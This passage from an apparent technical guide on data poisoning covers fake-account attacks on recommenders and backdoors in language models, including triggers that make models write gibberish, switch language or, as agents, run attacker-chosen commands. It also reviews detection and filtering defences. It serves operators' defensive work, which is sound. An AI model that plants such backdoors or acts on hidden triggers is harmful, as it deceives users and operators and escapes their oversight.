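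Huang and colleagues also ran the older attacks against the same recommender. The table shows their results on MovieLens 1M, a dataset of film ratings from 6,040 people. Each attack could add 302 fake accounts, equal to 5% of the number of genuine users. The hit ratio measures appearances in the top 10. The last row repeats the worked example.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | Dataset | Fake accounts | Hit ratio, randomly chosen items | Hit ratio, unpopular items |
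|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | MovieLens 1M | 0 | 0.17% | 0% |
| Random profiles | Average ratings | MovieLens 1M | 302 | 0.69% | 0.24% |
| Bandwagon: random profiles with some very popular items | Average ratings and which items are popular | MovieLens 1M | 302 | 0.80% | 0.34% |
| Optimised against matrix factorisation (Li, Wang and colleagues) | All ratings, but the wrong type of model | MovieLens 1M | 302 | 0.60% | 0.29% |
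| Optimised against deep recommenders (Huang and colleagues) | All ratings and the model | MovieLens 1M | 302 | 0.99% | 0.60% |
| Fake co-visits | Each item's public recommendations | Worked example | 23 | Overtakes one rival | – |

For a randomly chosen film, the simplest attack achieved more than two thirds of the best attack's hit ratio. The attack optimised against matrix factorisation did worse than random profiles because it was designed for a different type of model. Keeping the algorithm secret therefore gives an operator limited protection. Hiding the ratings also helps little. When Huang and colleagues let their attacker see only 30% of the ratings, the hit ratio fell from 0.99% to 0.92%.

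The number of accounts mattered more. On a smaller dataset with 943 users, increasing the share of fake accounts tenfold, from 0.5% to 5%, raised the hit ratio for unpopular films about thirtyfold, from 0.07% to 2.06%. An operator who tests a small attack and finds almost no effect therefore can't assume that a larger one would have only slightly more.

The accounts also need to rate the target. In a test where they did not automatically rate it, random profiles, bandwagon profiles and the matrix factorisation attack had no effect even at 5%. The attack designed for deep recommenders still worked, but less well. An unexplained rise in one item's users is therefore a useful warning sign.

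### IndirectAD and the 0.05% figure

Direct promotion is inefficient if the target item has little in common with the people the attacker wants to reach. Mao and colleagues designed *IndirectAD* to get around this with a second item, the trigger, which is easier to recommend to those people. The fake accounts use both items, so the recommender learns to associate them, and promoting the trigger to those people also promotes the target.

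To choose the trigger, the attacker briefly tries to promote each candidate item in the stand-in model and picks the one that responds best. The fake accounts start with random activity plus the trigger and the target, and an optimisation procedure then adjusts that activity to promote both. Choosing the trigger by a simpler method, which picked items already more popular with the audience than with other users, roughly halved the hit ratio on Amazon Books, a dataset of book reviews.

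The main results on Amazon Books, counting appearances in the top 20, are as follows. ItemAE and Mult-VAE are recommenders built on neural networks.

| Recommender and audience | 10 accounts (0.1%) | 5 accounts (0.05%) |
|---|---|---|
| WRMF, people with similar tastes | 1.14% | 0.38% |
| ItemAE, people with similar tastes | 0.76% | 0.10% |
| Mult-VAE, people with similar tastes | 0.76% | 0.48% |
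| WRMF, people chosen at random | 0.40% | 0.01% |
| WRMF under the closest earlier attack, either audience | 0% | 0% |

These effects are small in absolute terms. All the hit ratios for people with similar tastes are multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests the group had 1,050 people. If so, 1.14% is twelve people and 0.38% is four. The target also stayed far down the list for nearly everyone else. In a separate test with a hit ratio of 0.36%, its average rank was about 20,338 out of 20,679 items.

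The number of fake accounts is small partly because the dataset is small. Amazon Books has 21,965 users after filtering, and Mao and colleagues calculated the number of fake accounts as a percentage of only half of them. On MovieLens 1M, 0.05% therefore came to one account, not the three that the full number of users would suggest. The average book in the filtered data has eight recorded interactions, so ten fake accounts, or 0.1% by this count, can more than double the interactions recorded for an ordinary book. A book with 5,000 genuine readers would be much harder to influence with the same number of accounts.

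The zeros also make the comparison with the earlier attack look clearer than it is. Mao and colleagues later repeated the test with randomly chosen users while studying detection. With ten accounts, the earlier attack reached 0.31% and *IndirectAD* 0.74%. With five, the figures were 0.15% and 0.19%, a gap about as large as the variation between runs. On MovieLens 1M, the unpoisoned WRMF recommender had a hit ratio of 5.36% in one test and 5.82% in another. One fake account raised it from 5.82% to 6.20%, a smaller difference than between the two clean tests.

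*IndirectAD* shows that ten accounts can be enough to get an obscure item recommended to some users on a sparse dataset. The evidence for five accounts is much weaker. On a larger platform, the number needed would depend on the target item's record and the items competing with it, and the accounts would also have to get past the platform's fraud checks.

### Fake reviews

Some recommenders also learn from the text of reviews. *RAGAN*, the attack by Yang, Li and colleagues, creates fake users with both ratings and written reviews. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, writes the reviews from the product's name, picture and description, using real reviews of similar products as examples. It varies the style so that the reviews appear to come from different people.

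The hit ratios in *RAGAN* are far higher than in the studies above. On a dataset of Amazon musical instruments with 1,429 users and 900 products, adding 3% fake users, about 43 accounts, put the target in the top 10 of 63% of real users when the recommender was WRMF. But random profiles without reviews reached 26% in the same test. The average product has about eleven reviews, so 43 new ratings make almost any product one of the most rated in the dataset. On a denser Yelp sample, with about twice as many reviews per business, *RAGAN* reached 25%.

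WRMF also doesn't read reviews, so the text affected it only by helping the attacker's own model choose better ratings for the fake profiles. DeepCoNN, a recommender that does read reviews, is a better test of the text. With seven accounts, *RAGAN* got the target shown to 33% of users, compared with 12% for an earlier attack whose reviews came from GPT-2, an older and weaker language model. Without either attack, nobody saw the target. The two attacks also chose their ratings differently, so better writing may not explain the whole gap.

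For an operator, the main change is that attacks take less labour. Writing 43 plausible and varied sets of reviews by hand would take days, but a language model can produce them with little human effort. A threat model that relies on this effort to limit attackers is therefore out of date.

### Recommenders trained on people's devices

A federated recommender keeps each person's ratings on their own device. The device downloads the shared model, calculates how the model should change to fit those ratings, and sends only this update to a server, which combines updates from many devices. This protects privacy, but the server can't check an update against the ratings behind it.

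In a federated recommender, an attacker who controls a device can calculate the change to the model that would help the target item most and send it directly, even if no set of ratings would produce that change. A fake account in a normal recommender can do no more for an item than give it five stars or click on it.

Yan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Spattack*, used this to reach a particular group, such as older people, whom the attacker identifies by items they have used. The malicious devices create two sets of imaginary users, one resembling the group and one resembling everyone else, and send updates that move the target towards the first set and away from the second. On MovieLens 1M, six malicious accounts (0.1% of users) put the target in the top 5 recommendations for everyone in the group and for 3.8% of other users.

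The groups that the attacker aimed at were small. The results for Steam, a dataset of video game users, suggest a group of 61 people out of 3,753. Seven malicious accounts got the target item shown to the whole group, but also to 6.3% of everyone else, or about 230 people, so most people who saw the item were outside the group.

The attack can be stopped at this scale on some datasets. When the server used the median of the updates, which limits the influence of a few extreme ones, the target disappeared from the top 5 on both MovieLens datasets. However, the median also discards most genuine updates, which makes the recommendations worse. The defense stopped working once at least 1% of users were malicious. Results for ordinary recommenders can't be applied to federated ones, because an account that can send any update has far more influence than one that can only rate items.

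### Recommenders built on language models

Recommenders that use large language models learn from descriptions of items as well as from people's behaviour. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) studies recommenders that predict the next item from the items a person has already chosen. In tests on three datasets, the promoted item appeared in more people's top 50 recommendations as the share of fake users rose from 0.5% to 2%.

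The target also appeared in some lists when there were no fake users. The study concludes that the model's recommendations do not depend only on past behaviour. This gives sellers a second way to influence the result, because they usually write their own product descriptions. Operators should therefore record who can change item descriptions and test those changes separately, because a test that only adds fake accounts may miss part of the exposure.

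Other work from 2026 covers attacks on newer recommender designs. *VENOMREC* promotes items in recommenders that combine several kinds of content, such as text and images. *AlignPoison* targets generative recommenders, which produce the next item's identifier piece by piece.

### From accounts to money

Counting the real people an attack reaches makes the studies easier to compare and helps estimate costs. The figures below are calculated from the published hit ratios and the number of users in each dataset.

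| Attack | Fake accounts | Extra people who see the target | Accounts per extra person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, MovieLens 1M, top 10 | 302 | About 50 | 6 |
| *IndirectAD*, Amazon Books, top 20 | 10 | About 12 | 0.8 |
| *IndirectAD*, Amazon Books, top 20 | 5 | About 4 | 1.25 |
| *RAGAN*, musical instruments, DeepCoNN, top 10 | 43 | About 800 | 0.05 |

A published index, such as the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, can supply account prices for a real estimate. Prices vary by platform and over time, but this may not affect the conclusion. In the shop example, 23 accounts would cost $23 at an assumed price of one dollar each, $2.30 at ten cents, and $115 at five dollars. None of these sums would deter a seller who expects even modest extra sales, so the price of an account gives little protection to a recommender that learns from clicks.

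The activity that the recommender learns from can cost an attacker much more than the accounts. Suppose the recommender counts only purchases, the popular item costs $20, and the attacker sells the target for $30 and pays the shop a 15% fee. For each account, the attacker then spends $20 on the popular item and loses $4.50 in fees on the target, so the attack costs about $590 before delivery instead of $23. Giving purchases more weight than clicks therefore raises the attacker's costs more than a moderate rise in account prices would. This defense is weaker if the recommender still counts refunded purchases, because they cost the attacker little.

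### Attacks on real platforms

There is little published evidence of real attacks. Yang, Li and colleagues repeat a claim from earlier papers that Amazon, Sony and eBay have reported such attacks, but they don't give dates, effects or the number of accounts involved. A 2024 survey, *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, lists research on large-scale detection of fake clicks in e-commerce recommendations. This suggests that fake clicks are a practical concern, but it doesn't show how many are needed to change what people see.

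Researchers have also tested attacks on live services. Mao and colleagues report that Yang, Gong and Cai carried out their co-visit attack on YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp. Another group attacked YouTube, Google and Amazon without fake accounts, by making real users' browsers send requests that changed those users' histories. Huang and colleagues note that this method is hard to use on a large scale and doesn't work on recommendations that depend only on the item being viewed. These experiments are old, and the companies may have changed their systems since, but recommenders still use similarity between items. *The Like Trap* (2026) attacks a recommender that scores items by similarity and likes, and cites technical accounts from Pinterest and Twitter to show that real platforms use this approach.

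No public case shows how many fake accounts it takes to change a recommender, so operators have to measure this on a copy of their own system. They can first use the formula for shared users to find items that few accounts could promote. They then add 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 fake accounts to the copied training data, each interacting with the target item and some popular items, and retrain the model each time. Huang and colleagues trained their recommender 30 times for each result because the recommendations varied between runs. Fewer runs may be enough, but operators also need several runs without fake accounts to see how much the hit ratio varies on its own.

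The smallest number of accounts that moves the hit ratio clearly beyond this variation should be compared with the number an attacker could afford. Separate measurements for new items, niche items and small groups of users are useful because an average over the whole catalogue would hide the most exposed ones. Random profiles are good enough for a first test, but a more skilled attacker may need fewer accounts, so the result is not a safe limit.

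## When the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share

When a company's training set grows from 10,000 examples to 100,000, whether an attacker needs ten times as many bad examples can depend on the attacker's goal. Ruining the word-counting spam filter described earlier for all mail takes a roughly constant share of the messages, but turning it against one rarely mentioned supplier takes a roughly constant number. The distinction matters more for language models, because even a tiny share of their training data is a huge amount of text. Earlier research on poisoning them often assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which is 260 million tokens (words or parts of words) for a model trained on 260 billion.

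### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports the largest test of this assumption so far. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained language models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text.

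Each poisoned document started with an ordinary passage, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appears. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as successful if adding the trigger to a prompt raised the output's perplexity by more than 50.

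The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500. The table shows the results for 250 documents, which contain about 420,000 tokens. The perplexity figures are approximate, read from charts Anthropic published.

| Parameters | Training text | Poisoned share of tokens | Increase in perplexity by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 240 |
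| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The smallest model had the largest share of poisoned text but showed the weakest effect. The two largest models started to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so an operator shouldn't treat 100 as a safe number.

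These results alone don't prove that the amount of clean text makes no difference, because the models trained on more text were also larger. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. The 600-million-parameter model started to produce gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether it was training on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens.

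Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more poisoned examples when many arrived in the same batch, the group of examples it processes before each update. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. If so, shuffling the training data helps the attacker by spreading the poisoned examples over many batches.

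### Fine-tuning on a smaller dataset

Most operators fine-tune an existing language model, training it further on their own, much smaller dataset, rather than training one from scratch. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to answer in German after a trigger. The attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to work at least 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest.

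They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse the rest. The following formula fitted the results:

success rate = 0.86 × *n*<sup>−(0.86<sup>*β*</sup>)</sup>

Here *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, *β* is about 30 when *n* is 1,000, 32 when it is 10,000 and 34 when it is 100,000. By this estimate, the attacker needs only about two more examples each time the dataset grows tenfold. The formula predicts this slow growth better than it predicts how many examples an attack needs. The equivalent formula for GPT-3.5-turbo gives 32 to 37 examples, well below the 50 to 90 needed in the experiments.

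Training settings had a larger effect than dataset size. In a test with 1,000 examples, a sixteenfold increase in the learning rate (how far each update changes the model) cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. An operator who copies a number from a published experiment could therefore be wrong by a factor of four or more.

The Llama experiment also doesn't show whether thousands of extra refusals would have weakened the backdoor. Almost all the clean data that Souly and colleagues added consisted of harmless questions. The clean examples most relevant to the attack, harmful requests followed by refusals, always equalled the poisoned ones in number.

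### Why more clean data may not help

A model learns how to respond to a rare trigger almost entirely from examples that contain it. If an attacker invents a phrase, no legitimate message contains it, so adding more legitimate mail gives a spam filter no evidence against the attacker's messages. A language model doesn't score each phrase separately, but adding clean text without the trigger also does little to change its response to the trigger.

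An availability attack has to change the model's response to ordinary inputs, and clean examples of those inputs pull the model back. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much corrupted training text raised language models' perplexity on clean text. The increase approximately followed a power law:

relative increase in perplexity ≈ *C* × *ε*<sup>*a*</sup>

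*C* is a constant and *ε* is the poisoned share. In a standard mathematical model, the exponent *a* is 2 because poisoning moves the model away from its best settings by a distance proportional to *ε*, and near those settings the error grows with the square of the distance. In the experiments, the exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare but influential examples in the data. But the damage still depends on the share. If an operator collects ten times as much clean data and the attacker adds nothing, the damage falls to a tenth when *a* is 1 and to a hundredth when *a* is 2.

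Adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers, which contained no German, for prompts that included the name Michael. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, for prompts without the name, the copy answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

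Their explanation is that the poisoned lists alone don't show whether the German goes with the name or with the task of writing numbers. The clean lists rule out the task, which leaves the name. They describe this with a simple regression model:

strength of the backdoor = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*<sub>p</sub> + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*<sub>c</sub>))

There are *n*<sub>p</sub> poisoned and *n*<sub>c</sub> clean examples, and *q* measures how similar the clean ones are to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly the model resists linking the new behaviour to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use 50 and 1,500 as an illustration. With those values, 5,000 poisoned examples and *q* at 1, the formula gives:

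| Clean examples | Strength of the backdoor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 76% |
| 1,000,000 | 77% |

As clean data increases, the backdoor's strength approaches a limit that depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This agrees with the experiments, where the model needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones to learn the behaviour. The formula doesn't cover cases where the poisoned share was so low that batches contained less than one poisoned example on average. In those cases, adding clean data weakened the backdoor again.

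The kind of clean data also matters. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the German responses disappeared. So even if a model trained only on a suspicious batch behaves normally, an operator can't assume the batch is harmless.

### When dilution and later training work

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) found that a larger training set does reduce memorisation of private or copyrighted text. The researchers inserted biographies, book passages and test questions into 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of training text, repeating some of them up to 256 times. Models trained on the larger set memorised a text less well, even when it appeared the same number of times. These texts had no rare trigger and consisted mostly of ordinary language, which may be why dilution worked. The models also forgot texts that appeared only early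 in training.

Backdoors can fade in a similar way. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Backdoors added in fine-tuning almost disappeared after 100,000 further clean examples. Training directly against the behaviour was much faster. After training on 100 German questions with English answers, the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor worked less than 30% of the time. However, training against the behaviour requires the operator to know what the backdoor does.

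The models in the main experiment wrote normally when the trigger was absent, and the experiment didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic also notes that the result may not hold for models above 13 billion parameters or for more harmful behaviours, which earlier research found harder to plant. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 250 documents can permanently corrupt any model. Anthropic considers getting documents into the training set a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents.

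### Larger models and more complex behaviours

*Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English and French language models with deliberately planted, harmless triggers that make them switch language. The triggers worked more than 89% of the time in the model with 1.5 billion parameters and more than 98% of the time in those with 8 and 24 billion. Larger models can clearly learn such backdoors, but these success rates don't show how many examples a 24-billion-parameter model needs.

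In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor meant to cause a more dangerous behaviour, running a command chosen by the attacker. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, some of them poisoned, and then turned the models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor survived all the later training, which used only clean data. The success rates below are the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. They come from one 4-billion-parameter model at each level of poisoning, with a rare string of characters as the trigger.

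| Poisoned share | Documents | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | About 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

Hu and colleagues attribute the slight rise in the last row to random variation between single runs. The 2,500 documents were about 200 tokens each, so together they contained about as much text as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. That amount made models of every size write gibberish but rarely made this agent run the command. The agent's extra training may explain part of the difference.

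The agent experiment kept the total amount of text the same, so the number and share of poisoned examples fell together, and the result doesn't show which one matters for this behaviour. It does suggest that larger models are easier to poison. In a test with a different trigger, a type of file path in the user's own request, three models trained on the same amount of text. Poisoning 0.1% of the data succeeded on 13% of prompts for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest.

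The evidence doesn't support a 250-document threshold for every attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says the gibberish result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex way of stealing data.

### Medical misinformation

Some attacks work without a trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, added medical misinformation to language models' training data. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the research took place, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. The corrupted models still did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests.

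Data poisoning can raise a model's risk of harm without making most of its answers wrong. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reported that the "entire training set becomes likely to propagate errors", but the errors come from the trained model.

The 0.001% is a share of all the training data, most of which has nothing to do with the medical topics under attack. The poisoned share of the text on those topics must have been higher, and it varies by topic. In the study's supplement, Alber and colleagues counted how often medical terms appear in The Pile, a large public collection of training text. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, while the names of specific drugs were among the rarest. Because there is much less correct text about a rare drug than about depression, a false claim about the drug may need fewer documents to have an effect.

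Alber and colleagues also built a check that compares a model's answers with a database of known medical relationships, so it can help even when nobody has found the poisoned documents. It caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines that catch rate with the share of warnings that were correct, was 85.7%, which implies that about one in five warnings was false.

### Choosing between number and share

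An operator should express the attack budget as a number of poisoned examples if a larger training set would not contain more of the clean examples that teach the model the correct response to the input under attack. A share of the training set is the better measure if those clean examples would increase as the set grows.

| What the attacker wants to change | Clean examples that work against the attack | Measure to use | Poisoned examples needed if the training set grows tenfold |
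|---|---|---|---|
| The response to an invented phrase | Almost none | Number | About the same |
| How a spam filter treats one supplier | Legitimate mail that names the supplier | Number, compared with that mail | More only if that mail also grows |
| Answers about one medical topic | Correct text on that topic | Share of the text on that topic | More, in proportion to the growth in that text |
| Accuracy on everything | Most of the training set | Share of the whole training set | About ten times as many |

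When it is unclear whether an attack depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training set, it is safer to calculate how many the attacker would need in each case and plan for the smaller number. Suppose a test shows that 100 poisoned messages, or 1%, change a filter trained on 10,000 messages. If the training set grows to 100,000, the attacker would still need 100 if the number matters and about 1,000 if the share matters, so the operator should assume that 100 are enough.

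Few experiments have tested the rule outside simple backdoors. The row on medical topics is an inference from how often those topics appear. No experiment has separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share for complex agent behaviours or for models above 13 billion parameters, and there is no published test on a mail filter built from a language model.

Operators can run that test on a copy of their own system. They train it several times on each of three mixes: 10,000 clean and 50 poisoned examples, 40,000 clean and 50 poisoned, and 40,000 clean and 200 poisoned. If the attack works about equally well with the first two mixes, the number matters more. If it is clearly weaker with the second but recovers with the third, the share matters more. If it almost always works with all three, operators need to repeat the test with fewer poisoned examples, and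 if it almost never works, with more.

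## Screening accounts and examples before training

Collecting more clean data may not help against an attacker who needs only a few dozen accounts or examples, so operators also try to find malicious accounts and examples before training. Screening accounts first makes sense because removing a fake account also removes everything it contributed. Operators start with quick checks on single profiles, then compare profiles with each other, and finally look at evidence about groups. They then filter the examples from the remaining accounts.

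### Single profiles

The simplest filters calculate a few statistics for each account. One is rating deviation, which measures how far an account's ratings are from each item's average. An account that gives five stars to a product with an average of three deviates by two stars. If it also rates 30 other items exactly at their averages, its mean deviation is only 0.06 stars, lower than almost any real person's. A filter therefore needs to flag accounts that match the averages too closely as well as those that differ too much. Rating deviation can't be used where the recommender learns from clicks instead of ratings.

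Another useful statistic is the share of unpopular items in a profile. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses it as one of two quick checks before one that takes more computation. Fake profiles filled with random items stand out because most items in a large catalogue are unpopular. But a profile with one obscure target and 30 bestsellers has a share of only 3% and passes. Both statistics require only the table of users and items, but they also flag real people with unusual tastes.

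### Profiles that are too alike

Fake accounts often resemble one another because one program made them all. The other quick check used by Li and colleagues therefore flags any account that is too similar to at least one other. It compares accounts using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few combinations of items that account for most of the differences between users, and so reduces a row of thousands of ratings to a short list of numbers. Comparing every pair is slow on a large platform, since a million accounts make about 500 billion pairs. The check also misses varied fake profiles and flags real people with nearly identical histories.

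Clustering methods look for whole groups of accounts. GAGE places accounts with similar connections near each other, then searches for clusters. DGA-MFCA also looks for accounts that rate items at the same time. CBS ("Catch the Black Sheep") starts with a few suspicious actions and spreads the suspicion through the graph of users and items.

Li and colleagues add a language model to the two quick checks. The model uses the titles and descriptions of the items in each suspicious profile to predict whether a real person would have chosen them together. They trained a small model for this on examples of real and fake users, with a larger penalty for missing a fake user than for flagging a real one.

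### The base-rate problem

Suppose 500 of a platform's million accounts are fake, and a detector catches 99% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the real accounts. It flags 495 fake accounts and 9,995 real ones, so only 4.7% of the flagged accounts are fake. Checking every flagged account by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 870 hours.

If *b* is the share of accounts that are fake, *d* the share of fakes the detector catches, and *f* the share of real people it flags, then

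share of flags that are right = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

For half the flags to be right in this example, the detector could flag no more than about one real person in 2,000.

Published tests usually have a much higher share of fake users. Li and colleagues added one fake user for every 100 real ones and tested six attacks. The first two columns of figures below are their averages on MovieLens 1M, and the last two are calculated from those averages using the formula.

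| Detector | Fakes caught | Real people flagged | Flags that are right, 1 fake per 100 real users | Flags that are right, 500 fakes in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect, based on PCA | 21% | 16.8% | 1% | 0.06% |
| GAGE | 40% | 24.9% | 2% | 0.08% |
| DGA-MFCA | 59% | 10.1% | 6% | 0.3% |
| CBS | 95% | 1.6% | 37% | 3% |
| SemanticShield | 100% | 0.07% | 93% | 42% |

Picking accounts at random would be right 1% of the time in the test and 0.05% on the large platform, so the PCA method was hardly better than guessing. It caught more than half of the fakes in the two oldest attacks and none in the four newer ones. GAGE caught every fake in one attack and none in three others.

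SemanticShield did far better, but the large platform would still get more wrong flags than right ones. On the other two datasets, of news readers and clothing buyers, it flagged 0.24% and 0.51% of real people. At those rates, only 17% and 9% of the platform's flags would be right. The detection rates for single attacks are all multiples of one in sixty, which suggests that each test had about 60 fakes, even on the news dataset, where 1% of users would be 500. A detector that catches all 60 could still miss up to 5% in the long run.

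Wrongly flagging 10,000 real customers would be a disaster if the operator banned them, but it may barely affect the average recommendation if the operator only leaves their data out of one training run. However, a filter that looks for unpopular items disproportionately removes real people with niche tastes. This makes it easier to promote a niche item, because the attacker has fewer real accounts to outnumber. Operators can avoid some of this damage by giving flagged accounts less weight or checking them further.

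### Evidence about groups

Operators often have evidence that isn't in the ratings table, such as the device, internet address or payment card behind an account, and when it registered and rated items. An account graph links accounts that share any of these. Shared devices and close timing are weak evidence against any one account, because families share computers and a sale brings in many customers at once. They are much stronger evidence when a detector has also flagged the accounts.

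Suppose the 500 fake accounts come in 20 batches of 25, and the accounts in each batch share a device or registered within the same few minutes. For simplicity, assume the real accounts also fall into groups of 25, such as the users of one office network. The operator now acts on a group only if the detector flags at least five of its members. If each real account has a 1% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, only about one real group in 220,000 has that many flagged members.

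| Rule | Fakes flagged | Real people flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each account separately | 495 | 9,995 | 4.7% |
| Groups with at least five flagged members | 500 | About 5 | 99% |
| The same, but the detector catches only 40% of fakes | About 495 | About 5 | 99% |
| The detector catches 99% of fakes, but also flags half the members of 40 real groups | 500 | About 1,000 | 33% |

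The group rule still works when the detector misses most individual fakes, so an attacker who makes each profile look more normal gains little if the accounts are still linked. The rule's main weakness, shown in the last row, is that the calculation depends on wrong flags being independent, and they may not be. For example, students in one class who all bought the same assigned books could look like a batch of fakes, so someone needs to check a flagged group before the operator acts on it.

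Small attacks can also stay below the threshold, since ten accounts spread over three devices may never produce a group with five flags. Grouping accounts by shared device also doesn't help against real people who coordinate on a forum. Operators can also group accounts by the items they used, because in the tests by Huang and colleagues described earlier, most attacks had no effect unless the fake accounts rated the target item. A group could be everyone who first used an obscure item in the same week. An attacker can avoid this by spreading the activity over months, but then has to maintain the accounts for longer.

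### Removing unusual examples

After screening accounts, the operator can look for examples that differ too much from others with the same label. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, start with a trusted set of examples whose origin and labels have been checked. They divide the set by label and give each example an outlier score, such as its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. The limit for each label is the score that 99% of its trusted examples fall below. The filter discards any new example that scores above the limit for its label.

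They tested this on Spambase, a collection of emails described by the presence or absence of 54 words and symbols. The classifier trained on 200 emails, and the filter used another 200 trusted ones. The attacker knew the classifier and its training data but didn't account for the filter, and added up to 40 poisoned emails, or 20% of the original training set. The table gives the share of test emails the classifier got wrong, averaged over ten random splits of the data.

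| Filter | No poison | 5% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 0.160 | 0.195 |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest trusted email | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Distance to the nearest of 20 random trusted emails | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.116 |
| One-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data | 0.114 | 0.122 | 0.137 |
| Local outlier factor, which compares how crowded an example's surroundings are | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

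Every filter undid most of the damage, and discarding some legitimate emails hardly affected accuracy. Two filters kept the error constant regardless of the amount of poison, which suggests that they removed all of it. The best filter may depend on the kind of data, though. Local outlier factor came first on Spambase but last on images of handwritten digits. Paudice and colleagues suspect that the large number of pixels in the images made crowding hard to estimate.

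The test doesn't show that the filter was worth having, because the trusted set was as large as the training set. The operator could have trained on the 200 trusted emails and ignored the rest. Such a filter is useful when a small trusted set can screen much more new data, so operators should test it with the proportions they have.

The filter also worked less well against a cruder attack. When Paudice and colleagues gave the wrong label to 20% of the emails, chosen at random, the error rose to 0.180, and filtering reduced it only to 0.149. Against the optimised attack, the same filter had reduced the error from 0.195 to 0.116. The randomly mislabelled emails were ordinary messages that looked much more like the rest, so they did less damage when unfiltered but were harder to filter out.

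### Activation clustering

A backdoor example can look normal and still have an unusual effect inside the model. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) look for this effect in a neural network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce for each input. In one test, they added a signature to the end of positive film reviews and labelled them negative. The network learned to classify ordinary negative reviews by their criticism and the poisoned ones by their signature, so the two groups produced different activations.

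The operator first trains a network on the suspect data, then runs every training example through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output. For each label, a program reduces these to a few dimensions and divides the examples into two clusters. It always finds two clusters, even in clean data, so the operator still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

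- Compare the sizes. Clean data tended to split roughly in half, while poisoned examples formed a smaller cluster.
- Measure how clearly the clusters separate, using the silhouette score. They suggest suspecting poison above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.
- Retrain without one cluster and classify its examples with the new model. If most positive reviews labelled negative now come out as positive, the labels were probably false.

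The method needs no trusted set, but it needs labels and a complete training run on data that may be poisoned. The resulting model should stay out of use until the check is finished. In the experiments, more than 99% of poisoned examples ended up in a different cluster from the legitimate ones.

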